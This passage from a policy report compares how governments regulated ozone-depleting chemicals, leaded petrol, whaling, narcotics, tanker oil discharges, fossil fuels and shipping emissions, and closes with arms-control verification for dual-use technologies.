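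Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the negotiations, disagrees. In a reply published in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), he says that DuPont and the other American producers "screamed bloody murder" about the 50 per cent cut until early 1988. This counts against the idea that DuPont secretly wanted its product banned, but less so if the company objected only to the speed. Maxwell and Briscoe report that it wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years. Parson also rejects the story that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough and that the US government pushed the treaty to exploit it. He traces the story to a 1993 paper that relied on interviews at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), DuPont's British competitor. Maxwell seems to have been a co-author of that paper, but his 1997 account with Briscoe relies only on DuPont's confidence that it could out-engineer smaller companies,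 not on a breakthrough.

Fear of American law explains the industry's support for international controls in 1986 better than profit does. The head of the industry's lobbying group and DuPont's environmental manager for CFCs both thought that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. The Clean Air Act let the EPA regulate a chemical if it could reasonably expect harm, without having to prove it. American producers had already lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market because of the aerosol ban, while European companies went on selling, and a treaty would at least bind those competitors too.

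There is little evidence that DuPont feared lawsuits. In the 1970s it had promised to stop producing CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health, and one of its own scientists sat on the Ozone Trends Panel, so its lawyers had reason to worry about selling them after March 1988. But Maxwell and Briscoe describe concerns about politics and reputation, not liability. They also report that DuPont officials denied another popular theory, that patent expiry had influenced the company.

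DuPont said it acted on the science. A company witness told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial consequences during the week of the decision. The announcement came less than three weeks after Heckert's letter, which makes it hard to deny that the panel's findings prompted the reversal. Falkner argues that the findings did not force DuPont to act, since most companies that used CFCs kept defending the 50 per cent cut. But DuPont could see that governments would soon demand deeper cuts, which made giving up a marginal product an easy choice. The choice might have been very different if CFCs had brought in half of the company's revenue.

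The new business disappointed DuPont. Electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards with water or to skip cleaning altogether, so DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress also put a windfall tax on CFCs and limited some of the substitutes.

### Did the substitutes come first?

Whether substitutes for CFCs came before the rule restricting them or because of it depends on what counts as a substitute. The order matters because a rule that has to wait for a substitute may never be adopted.

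Chemists knew early of suitable replacements for CFCs. Parson says any competent chemist in 1974 could have listed a couple of dozen. They included hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone than CFCs, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and don't damage ozone. The political scientist Roger Pielke notes in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. *Lost in Ozone Again* (2011) quotes an anonymous former lobbyist for a car-parts association, who recalled that before the Senate voted on the treaty, the industry already knew of alternatives that were more expensive and slightly worse but would do the job.

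Products that customers could buy and install came later. Around 1980, DuPont told regulators that the alternatives would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and need ten years of research. According to Parson, DuPont repeated this in mid-1986, having done no further work. That September it estimated it could sell alternatives in volume within about five years "if the necessary incentives were provided". Companies still had to test the chemicals for toxicity, build factories and redesign equipment. Parson dates the important breakthroughs from early 1988 onwards. In 1988 observers did not expect large-scale production of HFC-134a before 1993, but a year later DuPont was planning to start by the end of 1990.

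Parson and Pielke therefore disagree less than their exchanges suggest. In 1987 governments knew that substitutes were chemically possible, but no company had shown that it could make and sell them for most uses. The best evidence that regulation led companies to develop substitutes is that DuPont stopped funding research on them when the threat of regulation receded and started again when it returned. Without regulation, companies probably wouldn't have brought the substitutes to market, since nobody wanted to pay more for a refrigerant that worked no better.

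Companies that used ozone-destroying chemicals found some of the substitutes themselves. In 1988 experts thought that CFC-113, the solvent that electronics companies used on circuit boards, would be among the hardest to replace. The American telephone company AT&T and a small partner soon announced a cleaner derived from citrus fruit. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Refrigerator makers were much slower because they waited for the chemical companies to supply a similar replacement. Their sector used more ozone-depleting chemicals in 1990 than in 1985.

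### What the United States stood to gain

During the negotiations, some officials in the Reagan administration wanted only a freeze, but a cost-benefit study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped defeat them. The EPA produced similar estimates, which Barrett and Sunstein both discuss. The dollar figures below are for the United States alone, in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | Benefit | Cost | Ozone lost by 2050 | Ozone lost by 2100 |
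|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | – | – | 15.7% | 50% |
| US cuts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 10.4% | 49% |
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 1.9% | 1.2% |

Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer. The EPA projected that, without controls, skin cancer would kill more than five million Americans by 2165. The estimated value of preventing those deaths depends heavily on how much weight an economist gives to the distant future, and the EPA may have wanted a large number. But even if the agency had overstated the benefit by a factor of fifty, it would still have exceeded the cost to the United States of acting alone.

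The United States was therefore in a very different position from the countries in the last section's example, each of which lost 4 by its restraint and got back 1. Sunstein concludes that ozone was not a prisoners' dilemma, and notes that many countries cut CFCs earlier and further than the treaty required. Barrett puts more weight on enforcement and on the danger that production would move abroad. The last column of the table supports him, since it shows that if the United States had acted alone, other countries' growing emissions would have cancelled nearly all the benefit by 2100. The United States had reason to cut its CFCs without a treaty, but it needed one to protect the ozone layer for long.

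Other governments had less to gain. Fair-skinned people face most of the risk of skin cancer, so the agreement was less attractive to much of the developing world, which helps explain why the Fund was necessary. For the world as a whole, the benefits still well exceeded the costs. Sunstein, building on a 1997 Canadian study, puts the cost up to 2060 at $235 billion and the avoided damage to fisheries, crops and materials at $459 billion, not counting health benefits.

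In a response to Sunstein, Daniel Magraw objects that cost-benefit analysis is an unreliable guide to such decisions. The estimates show that American officials who favoured the treaty could argue for it on grounds of national interest alone, though the estimates don't prove what motivated each government.

### The CFC-11 breach

All countries were supposed to have stopped producing CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. The amount in the atmosphere should then have fallen steadily while old foam and refrigerators leaked what they still held. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, most likely because somebody was making the gas again, though no country had reported any production.

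The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found foam manufacturers in China who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced the gas by combining air samples from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan with wind models. They found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and that the increase came mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Nobody has firmly located the rest, partly because large areas of the world are too far from any monitoring station.

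China inspected foam factories and closed illegal plants. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the rise. The treaty's members had missed illegal production for about five years, even though they had paid to close and audit China's CFC industry. They caught it because CFC-11 production, unlike most banned activities, leaves a trace that scientists could measure from thousands of kilometres away. The gas has no natural source and stays in the air for decades.

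### When the substitute became the problem

HFCs don't harm the ozone layer, but they trap heat. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-134a warms the planet about 1,400 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Replacing CFC-12 with it was still an improvement, since a tonne of CFC-12 traps several times as much heat as a tonne of HFC-134a. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path to Recovery* (Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, 2025) credits the Protocol with delaying climate tipping points. But HFC emissions grew quickly as more people bought air conditioners.

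In 2016 the members met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to reduce HFCs as well. The Kigali Amendment requires rich countries to cut them by 85 per cent by 2036, China and most other developing countries by 80 per cent by 2045, and India and several other hot countries by 85 per cent by 2047. UNEP estimates that this could avoid up to half a degree of warming by 2100. The amendment uses the same tools as the earlier agreements, including grace periods, payments from the Fund and, from 2033, a ban on trade in HFCs with countries that have not joined.

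Some companies again stood to gain from limits, this time on HFCs. By 2016 Honeywell and Chemours, which had taken over DuPont's refrigerant business, were selling a newer family of refrigerants that cause little warming. One of the new chemicals breaks down into trifluoroacetic acid, which persists in water, and some European regulators now want to restrict it.

### Was it an easy case?

Sceptics say that the ozone treaty teaches little about harder problems, because it dealt with one family of chemicals that a handful of companies made and could afford to lose. Pielke argues that the technical problem was trivial if, as Parson says, industry went from almost nothing to workable substitutes in about three years. *Lost in Ozone Again* argues that if people had been forced to choose between the ozone layer and refrigeration, "refrigeration would have won".

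Few participants thought the phase-out was easy. Benedick says that knowledgeable observers had long believed a treaty to control the chemicals was impossible. The European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union all opposed controls, and companies warned of ruinous costs and lost jobs. A government that trusted the industry's estimates in 1986 would have concluded that the chemicals would be hard to phase out. Some of what now looks like good luck, such as the low cost of the substitutes, came about because the controls gave companies a reason to develop them.

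But other advantages existed before any treaty. CFCs made up a small part of the price of a refrigerator, so customers barely noticed when the refrigerant became several times more expensive. The producers had thousands of other products to sell. The most powerful country involved would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had done so. A government cannot count on having these advantages when it tries to control another technology.

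The treaty's record shows how much industry interests and the availability of substitutes mattered. Under the same rules, with the same Fund and expert panels, members got rid of CFCs in rich countries within nine years but phased out methyl bromide more slowly because farmers fought to keep it. They set a 2020 phase-out date for HCFCs, in which DuPont and Atochem had invested heavily, and allowed another ten years for servicing old equipment. The Protocol does not control nitrous oxide, which also destroys ozone but comes largely from agriculture, where nobody has a simple replacement for fertiliser.

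## What happened when governments tried to control other profitable industries?

The Montreal Protocol eventually met all five conditions, so on its own it can't show which mattered most. Attempts to control other profitable industries met only some of them. Governments got rid of leaded petrol without a global treaty, for example, while whaling fleets emptied much of the Antarctic of whales under a treaty their own governments had signed.

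### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped petrol from igniting too early in the engine. Car makers could then build more powerful engines, and lead was the cheapest way for refiners to make the fuel those engines needed. By the 1970s almost all petrol contained lead, according to UN News' *End of leaded fuel use a 'milestone for multilateralism'*. Lead damages children's brains and causes heart disease, and according to UNEP's *The Fuels Campaign*, at least 90 per cent of human exposure to it came from leaded petrol.

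The phase-out of leaded petrol began with rules aimed at other pollutants. To meet American limits on exhaust fumes, car makers began fitting catalytic converters in the mid-1970s. Converters remove up to 95 per cent of common air pollutants, according to UNEP, but lead ruins the catalyst, so petrol stations had to stock unleaded fuel long before anybody banned the leaded kind. As evidence of harm to children grew, the EPA cut the lead allowed in a gallon by about 90 per cent between mid-1985 and early 1986. Japan completed its phase-out in 1983, the United States in 1996 and the European Union in 2000, according to *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline* in the trade publication Fuels & Lubes.

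Refiners could replace lead by processing the petrol further or by adding something else, such as ethanol, usually for a cent or two a litre. Poorer countries were still slow to switch. Many had old refineries, and few of their cars had catalytic converters, so drivers saw little reason to pay more. In 2002, when 117 countries were still using leaded petrol, UNEP set up a partnership of governments, companies and campaigners to end its use. Ipieca, the oil industry's environmental association, was a founding member. The partnership supported 86 countries and, as Smithsonian Magazine reports, tried to persuade consumers to accept the higher price. Sub-Saharan Africa stopped using leaded petrol in 2006, and Algeria, the last country to do so, stopped in July 2021.

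The makers of the lead additive had no substitute to sell and fought for what was left of the market. In 2010 the main remaining producer, Innospec, pleaded guilty to bribing Iraqi officials. Some of the bribes were meant to ensure that a rival additive failed a trial. But the oil and car companies were far bigger, and they could do without lead.

A treaty on leaded petrol was largely unnecessary, both because there was a good enough substitute and because the harm was mostly local. Lead from exhausts settles mostly near the road, so a country that bans leaded petrol gets most of the benefit whatever its neighbours do. The EPA estimated in 1985 that the benefits of its own cuts would be roughly ten times the cost. A government in that position has nothing to gain from free-riding. If most of the benefit had gone to foreigners, even an extra cent or two a litre might have been too much to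 ask.

Phasing out leaded petrol without a treaty was also slow. Algeria's phase-out came nearly four decades after Japan's, and children in the last countries to act breathed lead throughout that time. A fund and a timetable like those for CFCs might have sped up the process. It is also unclear how much UNEP's partnership helped. Fuels & Lubes reports that leaded petrol's share of the world market fell from over half in 1996 to almost nothing by 2007, but some of that fall came before the partnership existed. Small piston-engined aircraft still mostly burn leaded fuel, because an unleaded fuel that suits all their engines took decades longer to develop.

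### Whaling

Manufacturers once turned whale oil into margarine, soap and lubricants. After the Second World War, when fats were scarce, 15 nations signed a convention meant to conserve whales so that the industry could keep hunting them. It took effect in 1948 and set up the International Whaling Commission, which decided how many whales the fleets could kill.

The commission set the Antarctic limit in "blue whale units", counting one blue whale as equal to two fin whales or six sei whales. Fleets could therefore keep killing the rarest species as long as the total stayed within the limit. Until the 1960s all countries shared one limit, and the season closed when they reached it, so each fleet raced to catch whales before the others did. Any member could also exempt itself from a decision by objecting within 90 days. The marine biologists Ivashchenko and Clapham write in *Too Much Is Never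 Enough* that it was clear within a decade that the limits were too high and that many populations were shrinking.

The real catches were much larger than the commission knew. Ivashchenko and Clapham reconstructed the Soviet catches from once-secret industry reports and interviews with former whalers and scientists. They estimate that Soviet fleets killed about 534,000 whales and did not report almost 180,000 of them. The figures below are for the Antarctic between 1946 and 1986.

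| Species | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| All species | 185,768 | 338,336 |

Two Soviet fleets took about 25,000 humpbacks over the two seasons from 1959 to 1961. Whaling stations in Australia and New Zealand, which depended on the same animals, had to close.

Soviet whaling fleets broke the rules to meet production targets rather than to make the industry profitable. The state owned the industry and could run it at a loss. One estimate from the early 1980s found that producing whale oil cost 2.4 times as much as buying it, though the estimate relied on the false catch figures. Crews that met their targets earned bonuses of 25 to 60 per cent of their salary, and planners often used one year's catch as the next year's target. Soviet inspectors sailed with the fleets, and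 in 1966 those on one fleet recorded that 73 per cent of its catch had broken the rules. Two years later, when inspectors on the same fleet tried to stop the killing of undersized sperm whales, Moscow sent a telegram telling them to help the captains meet the plan.

False reports also led the commission into bad decisions. Soviet fleets in the North Pacific killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales and reported most of them as males. The commission therefore believed that whalers were taking too many males, and it lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage them to hunt the smaller females, which were already being overhunted. Japanese whalers also falsified their figures, on a smaller scale.

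International observers might have caught this, but the Soviet Union opposed them for years, and the commission didn't place any on the fleets until 1972. Large-scale cheating then stopped, though *Soviet illegal whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) found that some cheating continued. Missing verification is therefore the best explanation for the worst of the slaughter. It doesn't explain why the legal limits were too high, since the commission set those openly. Each government knew that other fleets would probably kill the whales its own fleet spared, and a shipowner with an expensive factory ship had little reason to want a quota that would pay off in thirty years.

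In 1982 the commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling. By then Britain, the Netherlands and Norway had given up Antarctic whaling, vegetable oils had replaced whale oil in food, and the Soviet Union was down to one fleet, which it retired in 1987. Most of the governments that voted for the moratorium had no whalers to protect, but the remaining whaling countries still stood to lose from it. Japan withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. Norway kept its objection and still hunts. Japan left the commission in 2019 and hunts in its own waters. Some whale populations have recovered strongly, but a recent estimate cited by Ivashchenko and Clapham put the right whales of the eastern North Pacific at about 30.

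### Narcotics

In the 1920s, morphine, heroin and cocaine were ordinary products of European drug companies. Factories in Germany, Switzerland, France and elsewhere made far more than doctors could use, and traffickers bought the surplus. A 1925 convention required an import certificate for each international shipment but did not limit how much a factory could make.

Governments added that limit in 1931. Under the new convention, each country estimated how much of each drug its patients and laboratories would need in the coming year. A supervisory body reviewed the estimates and made its own for countries that sent none, whether or not they had joined. Factories could make only enough to meet the total. If a country was importing more than its estimate, the other members had to stop exporting to it. The treaty therefore restricted trade, including trade with non-members, half a century before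 the Montreal Protocol did.

The licensed factories soon complied. Legal heroin production dropped from about nine tonnes in 1926 to about one tonne in 1931. This drop came before the new limits took effect in 1933, so it was partly due to the earlier certificates and to governments that withdrew licences from the worst firms. The companies had reason to comply because they had other medicines to sell and a reputation with doctors to protect. Their factories also had addresses, licences and books that inspectors could check.

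The traffickers still had customers and looked for other suppliers. They bought from factories in Istanbul until Turkey closed them in the early 1930s, and then from Bulgaria and from secret laboratories in China. After the Second World War, laboratories around Marseille supplied much of the heroin sold in the United States. In 1961 governments merged the earlier treaties into one and extended it to the opium poppy, the coca bush and the cannabis plant. The UN's drugs office estimates that 316 million people used a drug other than alcohol or tobacco in 2023, and that cocaine production reached a record of more than 3,700 tonnes that year.

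Users who were addicted, or who wanted the effect, had no legal alternative that did the same thing. Methadone treatment supports this explanation, because people dependent on heroin use much less of it when clinics give them methadone, a legal opioid. Another possible explanation is that drug production is easier to hide. A few people can refine heroin in a rented house, whereas a CFC plant would have been harder to conceal. The record doesn't show whether strong demand or ease of concealment mattered more.

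The drug treaties may have kept drug use lower than it would otherwise have been, though nobody can say by how much. Illegal drugs cost far more than they would in a legal market, and far fewer people use them than drink or smoke.

The licensed drug trade has also had failures. Governments decide what counts as "medical need", and companies can influence that decision. The United States raised its production quota for the painkiller oxycodone by almost 400 per cent between 2002 and 2013, while overdose deaths were climbing. In many poor countries, patients can hardly get morphine at all, partly because officials fear it will be diverted to illegal use and so make it difficult to prescribe.

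### Oil from tankers

After unloading, the crew of a 1950s tanker filled some of its cargo tanks with seawater to keep the ship stable, and rinsed out others. Before reaching the next port, they pumped the water overboard, along with oil that had clung to the tank walls. An average tanker discharged about 400 tonnes of oil per voyage this way, and the world's fleet discharged a million tonnes or more a year (Mitchell, 1995, *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*). Accidents released about half as much.

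Governments tried two kinds of rule. The first limited how much oil tankers could discharge. From 1978 a tanker could release no more than one fifteen-thousandth of its cargo capacity per voyage, or less than seven tonnes for a ship that carries 100,000. Crews could meet the limit without new equipment. They collected the oily water in one tank, let the oil rise, drained the water from underneath and loaded the next cargo on top of what was left.

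The second kind of rule, in the MARPOL treaty of 1973 and its 1978 protocol, required owners to install specific equipment. One requirement was segregated ballast tanks, which have their own pipes and never carry oil. Another was a system for washing the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of water. Crude dissolves the residue, which the ship can then deliver. Large tankers built after 1982 needed both, and older ones needed one or the other.

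Owners seemed likely to prefer the first rule and to obey it more. Governments had adopted it unanimously, oil companies had helped to write it, and it saved oil. Segregated tanks cost about $5 million a ship and earned the owner nothing. France, Japan, Greece, Norway and other countries with shipbuilders or independent tanker owners opposed them, and one analyst predicted in 1978 that compliance would be "negligible".

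The political scientist Ronald Mitchell found the opposite. *Regime design matters* (Mitchell 1994, reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg 2007) compared how the same industry responded to both rules over the same years. It used a register of the large tankers afloat at the end of 1991, which showed that 94 per cent of those built before 1980 had the required equipment, as did 98 per cent of the newer ones.

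Figures for discharges are rougher. Oil company surveys ended in 1977, just before the limit took effect. At that time, the companies' own ships were discharging about three times what the limit would allow, and independent ships about thirty times. Later studies by the US National Academy of Sciences assumed that half of all tankers were breaking the limit in 1981, and 15 to 20 per cent in 1989.

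| | Discharge limit | Equipment rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the owner | None; could save up to $17,000 a voyage in oil | $5 million a ship and $1,500 a voyage for segregated tanks |
| Chances to break it in 30 years | About 300 | One |
| Who could detect a breach | Sea and air patrols; ports where tankers load | Shipyard, classification society, insurer, any port |
| Usual penalty | A fine, on average never above $7,000 | No insurance, or detention at thousands of dollars a day |

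An owner who wanted to leave out the ballast tanks needed three other businesses to cooperate. A shipyard had to build the illegal ship. A classification society, a private body that inspects ships and certifies that they meet technical standards, had to approve it. An insurer, which would rely on the society's certificate, had to cover it. The ship could not trade without certification and insurance. None of these businesses would have gained much by helping, and a society that certified bad ships would have lost the trust on which its business depends.

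Port inspectors also checked whether ships complied. They already boarded ships to look at safety equipment, so checking one more certificate and the tanks added little work. In 1982 the maritime authorities of 14 European countries agreed to inspect a quarter of the ships that entered their ports each year. Several of those governments had opposed the ballast rule, but their inspectors still checked for compliance. Between 1984 and 1990 the share of ships with missing or inaccurate pollution certificates fell from 9 per cent to 1 per cent. MARPOL also gave ports the legal right to detain a ship that lacked the equipment, which no country, not even the United States, had done before the treaty took effect in 1983.

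The discharge limit depended on people who had little reason to enforce it. A patrol plane might photograph a slick without finding the ship that left it. If it did find the ship, the case usually went to the country where the ship was registered, which earned fees from the owner. Inspectors could have caught offenders at the ports where tankers loaded, since a tanker that arrived with completely clean tanks must have dumped its oil. But those ports were in oil-exporting countries, which would have lost business to less strict neighbours. One industry expert told Mitchell that there was no record of any prosecution under the one-fifteen-thousandth rule.

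Money explains part of the pattern. Washing with crude oil saved about $9,000 a voyage, and 89 per cent of owners of older ships, who could choose, installed washing equipment, while only 36 per cent segregated tanks. Oil companies cut their discharges when the oil price rose in 1973, years before the limit applied. Independent owners, who were paid for the oil they loaded rather than the oil they delivered, barely changed theirs. But money doesn't explain why owners of newer ships installed segregated tanks, because they did so at a loss.

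The other explanation is American power. The United States got the equipment rules adopted by threatening to impose its own on every tanker that entered its ports. Mitchell doubts that the threat could also have secured compliance, because the country took less than a fifth of the world's oil imports and owners could have equipped just enough ships to serve it.

Most experts agree that tankers' intentional oil discharges fell, though Mitchell concedes that the required equipment may have cost more than the cleaner sea was worth. The equipment added nearly 5 per cent to the price of a new tanker, and competitors had to pay for it too. The lesson that a rule is easier to check when it applies to a few large purchases has since come up in debates about AI chips.

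### Fossil fuels

Coal, oil and gas supply roughly four fifths of the world's energy, so restricting them affects nearly everything people make or do. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required only rich and formerly communist countries to cut their emissions, by an average of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and China, soon to be the largest emitter, had no target.

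Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level, but by 2011 they were almost a fifth above it. In December 2011 it announced that it would leave Kyoto. The government said that staying would mean spending about C$14 billion on emission credits from other countries. Canada faced no penalty for leaving. Under Kyoto's rules, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30 per cent in the next period, but it could avoid this by leaving or by refusing a target for that period. Nearly all the members that stayed met their targets, helped by traded credits, the collapse of Soviet industry and the 2008 recession.

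Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government chooses its own target instead of negotiating it with the others, reports on its progress and is supposed to choose a stricter target every five years. Nobody penalises a country that misses its target. Almost every country joined, as Barrett's "broad but shallow" argument would predict. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The latest UN climate summit, COP31, ended in an impasse, according to Eco-Business' *Asia urged to put own interests, not geopolitics, first*.

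### The shipping talks

Regulating shipping, which produces about 3 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions, looked more promising than the wider climate talks because the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency behind the MARPOL pollution treaty, already had inspectors, certificates and binding rules. In April 2025 its members approved a draft that would have made ships use steadily cleaner fuel. Owners of ships that missed the targets would have had to buy "remedial units", and the money would have helped poorer countries clean up their shipping. Most governments supported the draft, including the EU, China and Brazil, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026).

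The United States and Saudi Arabia led the opposition. Before the October 2025 vote on adopting the draft, the US government threatened countries that supported it with port fees, visa restrictions and other penalties. Members then narrowly voted to postpone the decision for a year. Trade threats normally discourage countries from staying out of a treaty, but the United States, a large market, used them to discourage countries from joining.

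On 4 December 2026, IMO members put off the decision again. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blames a handful of countries for the delay. In April 2027, members will negotiate over a weaker text, which replaces two sets of fuel targets with one that would later split in two. The text does not yet give numbers for the targets. Companies that miss the targets could invest in clean shipping projects and keep the returns, so some might profit from missing them. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

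Shipowners did not cause the delay. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, was disappointed and wants global rules soon so that companies can invest in ships that run on new fuels. It also wants these rules to replace regional carbon charges, so that its members don't pay twice. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote, because the organisation's member states still need to agree on how to implement and verify any rules. Biofuels made up only 1.2 per cent of the fuel that ships reported using in 2025, though this was more than double the share of the year before.

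### Is cheap solar power doing what the treaties didn't?

Solar panels now cost about a tenth of what they did in 2010, and in sunny places a new solar farm is often the cheapest way to generate electricity. The Global Carbon Project finds that solar and wind power and electric vehicles are meeting two thirds of the growth in energy demand in 2026. Most buyers chose solar panels without a treaty requiring them to. For many of them, solar power has become what unleaded petrol was to refiners, a slightly different product that does the same job for a similar or lower price.

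But meeting two thirds of the growth doesn't replace any of the coal, oil and gas that people already burn. The small dip expected in 2026 may not last, because it includes a 1.9 per cent fall in emissions from oil that the Global Carbon Project thinks is probably a short-term response to the conflict in Iran. Once deforestation and other changes in land use are included, total emissions are still rising, to 43.3 billion tonnes. Solar power also does little directly for ships, aircraft, steel or fertiliser.

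Another difference from leaded petrol is that few governments have banned fossil fuels now that a substitute exists. Without a ban, when some people switch to solar power, demand for coal and gas falls, the price drops and other people can afford to burn more. Refiners could switch to unleaded and keep selling petrol, but Saudi Arabia has no comparable product to replace its oil. This helps to explain why a cheaper substitute hasn't made climate negotiations easier.

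Treaties may still have helped to lower the price of solar panels. Germany guaranteed high payments for solar electricity from 2000, while it was preparing to meet its Kyoto target, creating a market large enough for manufacturers to learn to make panels cheaply. Chinese companies, with generous state support, then brought the price down much further. But both countries might have spent the money without Kyoto, since Germany also had a strong green movement and wanted to close its nuclear plants, and China wanted an export industry. As with CFCs, government policy helped to create the substitute, but the treaty's role is much less certain here.

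### Where the explanations compete

The comparison between whaling and tankers is the best case for verification. Both industries worked far out at sea, and both treaties relied at first on records that the crews kept. Compliance with the tanker rules became reliable only when governments regulated equipment that stayed on the ship for decades. But the tanker rules were also less of a burden. An owner could pay 5 per cent more for a ship and stay in business, whereas limits low enough to save the whales would have put many fleets out of work. Better inspection in 1950 might simply have led the Soviet Union to leave the whaling treaty.

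Support from the regulated companies is a poor predictor of whether a rule will succeed. Tanker owners fought the ballast rule but complied with it, while today's shipowners want a rule they can't get. The resistance of an industry's suppliers, such as oil producers, may matter more than that of the companies the rule regulates. Agreement about the harm is a poor predictor too, since governments have agreed for a century that heroin is dangerous and still haven't stopped the trade.

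The most consistent predictor of whether governments could control a product was whether it had a substitute, as leaded petrol and vegetable oils did and heroin and aviation fuel did not. But in most of these cases, the cost of giving up the product was falling as governments tightened the rules, so it is hard to tell whether the rules ended the business or it was already ending.

A commenter on *What does it take to ban a thing?*, an online essay about past bans, asked whether regulation had ever held back a hugely profitable technology that had no substitute nearly as good. None of these industries is a clear example. Tanker owners lost money because of the rules but kept carrying oil. The 1931 convention comes closer, because it made drug companies give up a lucrative trade whose customers had no alternative. The companies complied, and criminals began supplying those customers instead.

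## How have governments separated peaceful business from weapons?

Port inspectors could check a tanker's ballast tanks without learning anything its owner wanted to hide. Dual-use technologies are harder to inspect because the same equipment serves peaceful and military ends. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs, and a fermenter that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax. Governments want to keep the peaceful business and prevent the weapons, so inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating without exposing a country's defences or its companies' trade secrets.

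### The price of letting inspectors in

Countries that arm against each other often end up poorer and no safer, yet they seldom agree to stop. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, is incomplete because a country can prove that it isn't cheating by letting its rival inspect. But inspectors looking for banned weapons also learn about the permitted ones, including where they are and how to attack them.

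In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal requires monitoring that catches cheating often enough to deter it. The monitoring must also reveal so little else that the monitoring country would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned.

Suppose a country would gain 3 by arming in secret and lose 7 if its rival found out. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 30 per cent. Satellites alone give a 10 per cent chance, inspections of declared factories give 40, and free access to every military base gives 90. The country will never grant free access, because it would show the rival where to strike, but factory inspections are enough, so the two can agree. Now suppose secret arming would gain the country 13. Deterring it would then take a 65 per cent chance of detection. Factory inspections can't provide that, so the two can't agree, although both would prefer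 a deal. In this model, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the two could always agree, however tempting it was to cheat.

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed them to protect himself. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived. The CIA was trying to overthrow him and had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

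Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or aircraft. Battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them under construction, but a factory could switch quickly from airliners to bombers. Limits on bombers would have required inspectors, and Britain refused them, partly because they would have discovered how few military supplies it had (the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about the "bareness of the cupboard").

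In the early 1980s the United States demanded the right to inspect Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The two sides solved this problem in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, partly with a sensor that American negotiators devised for a missile factory. It could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

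Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. But much of their evidence is officials' own explanations for refusing inspections, and a government that didn't want a deal anyway could easily use secrecy as an excuse. The Iraqi case is stronger because Saddam and his officials discuss the risk in private on captured recordings.

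### Telling weapons from ordinary goods

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe argue that this problem is worst for technologies with low distinguishability and high integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It is low when the military and civilian versions look alike, come from the same production lines, are kept in similar places or can be converted quickly. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When a technology is widely used, its inspectors also see many unrelated things, so their visits put more secrets at risk.

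| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects: inspections are often unnecessary and reveal little (long-range missiles since the 1970s) | Modest prospects: governments rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections (warships, aircraft) |
| Hard to tell apart | Modest prospects: governments need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them (nuclear technology) | "Dead zone": governments need intrusive inspections and can't tolerate them (cyber weapons, recent drones) |

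These predictions were tested on 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time. In 1964, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles sat in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The two countries then agreed to limit missiles without any inspections.

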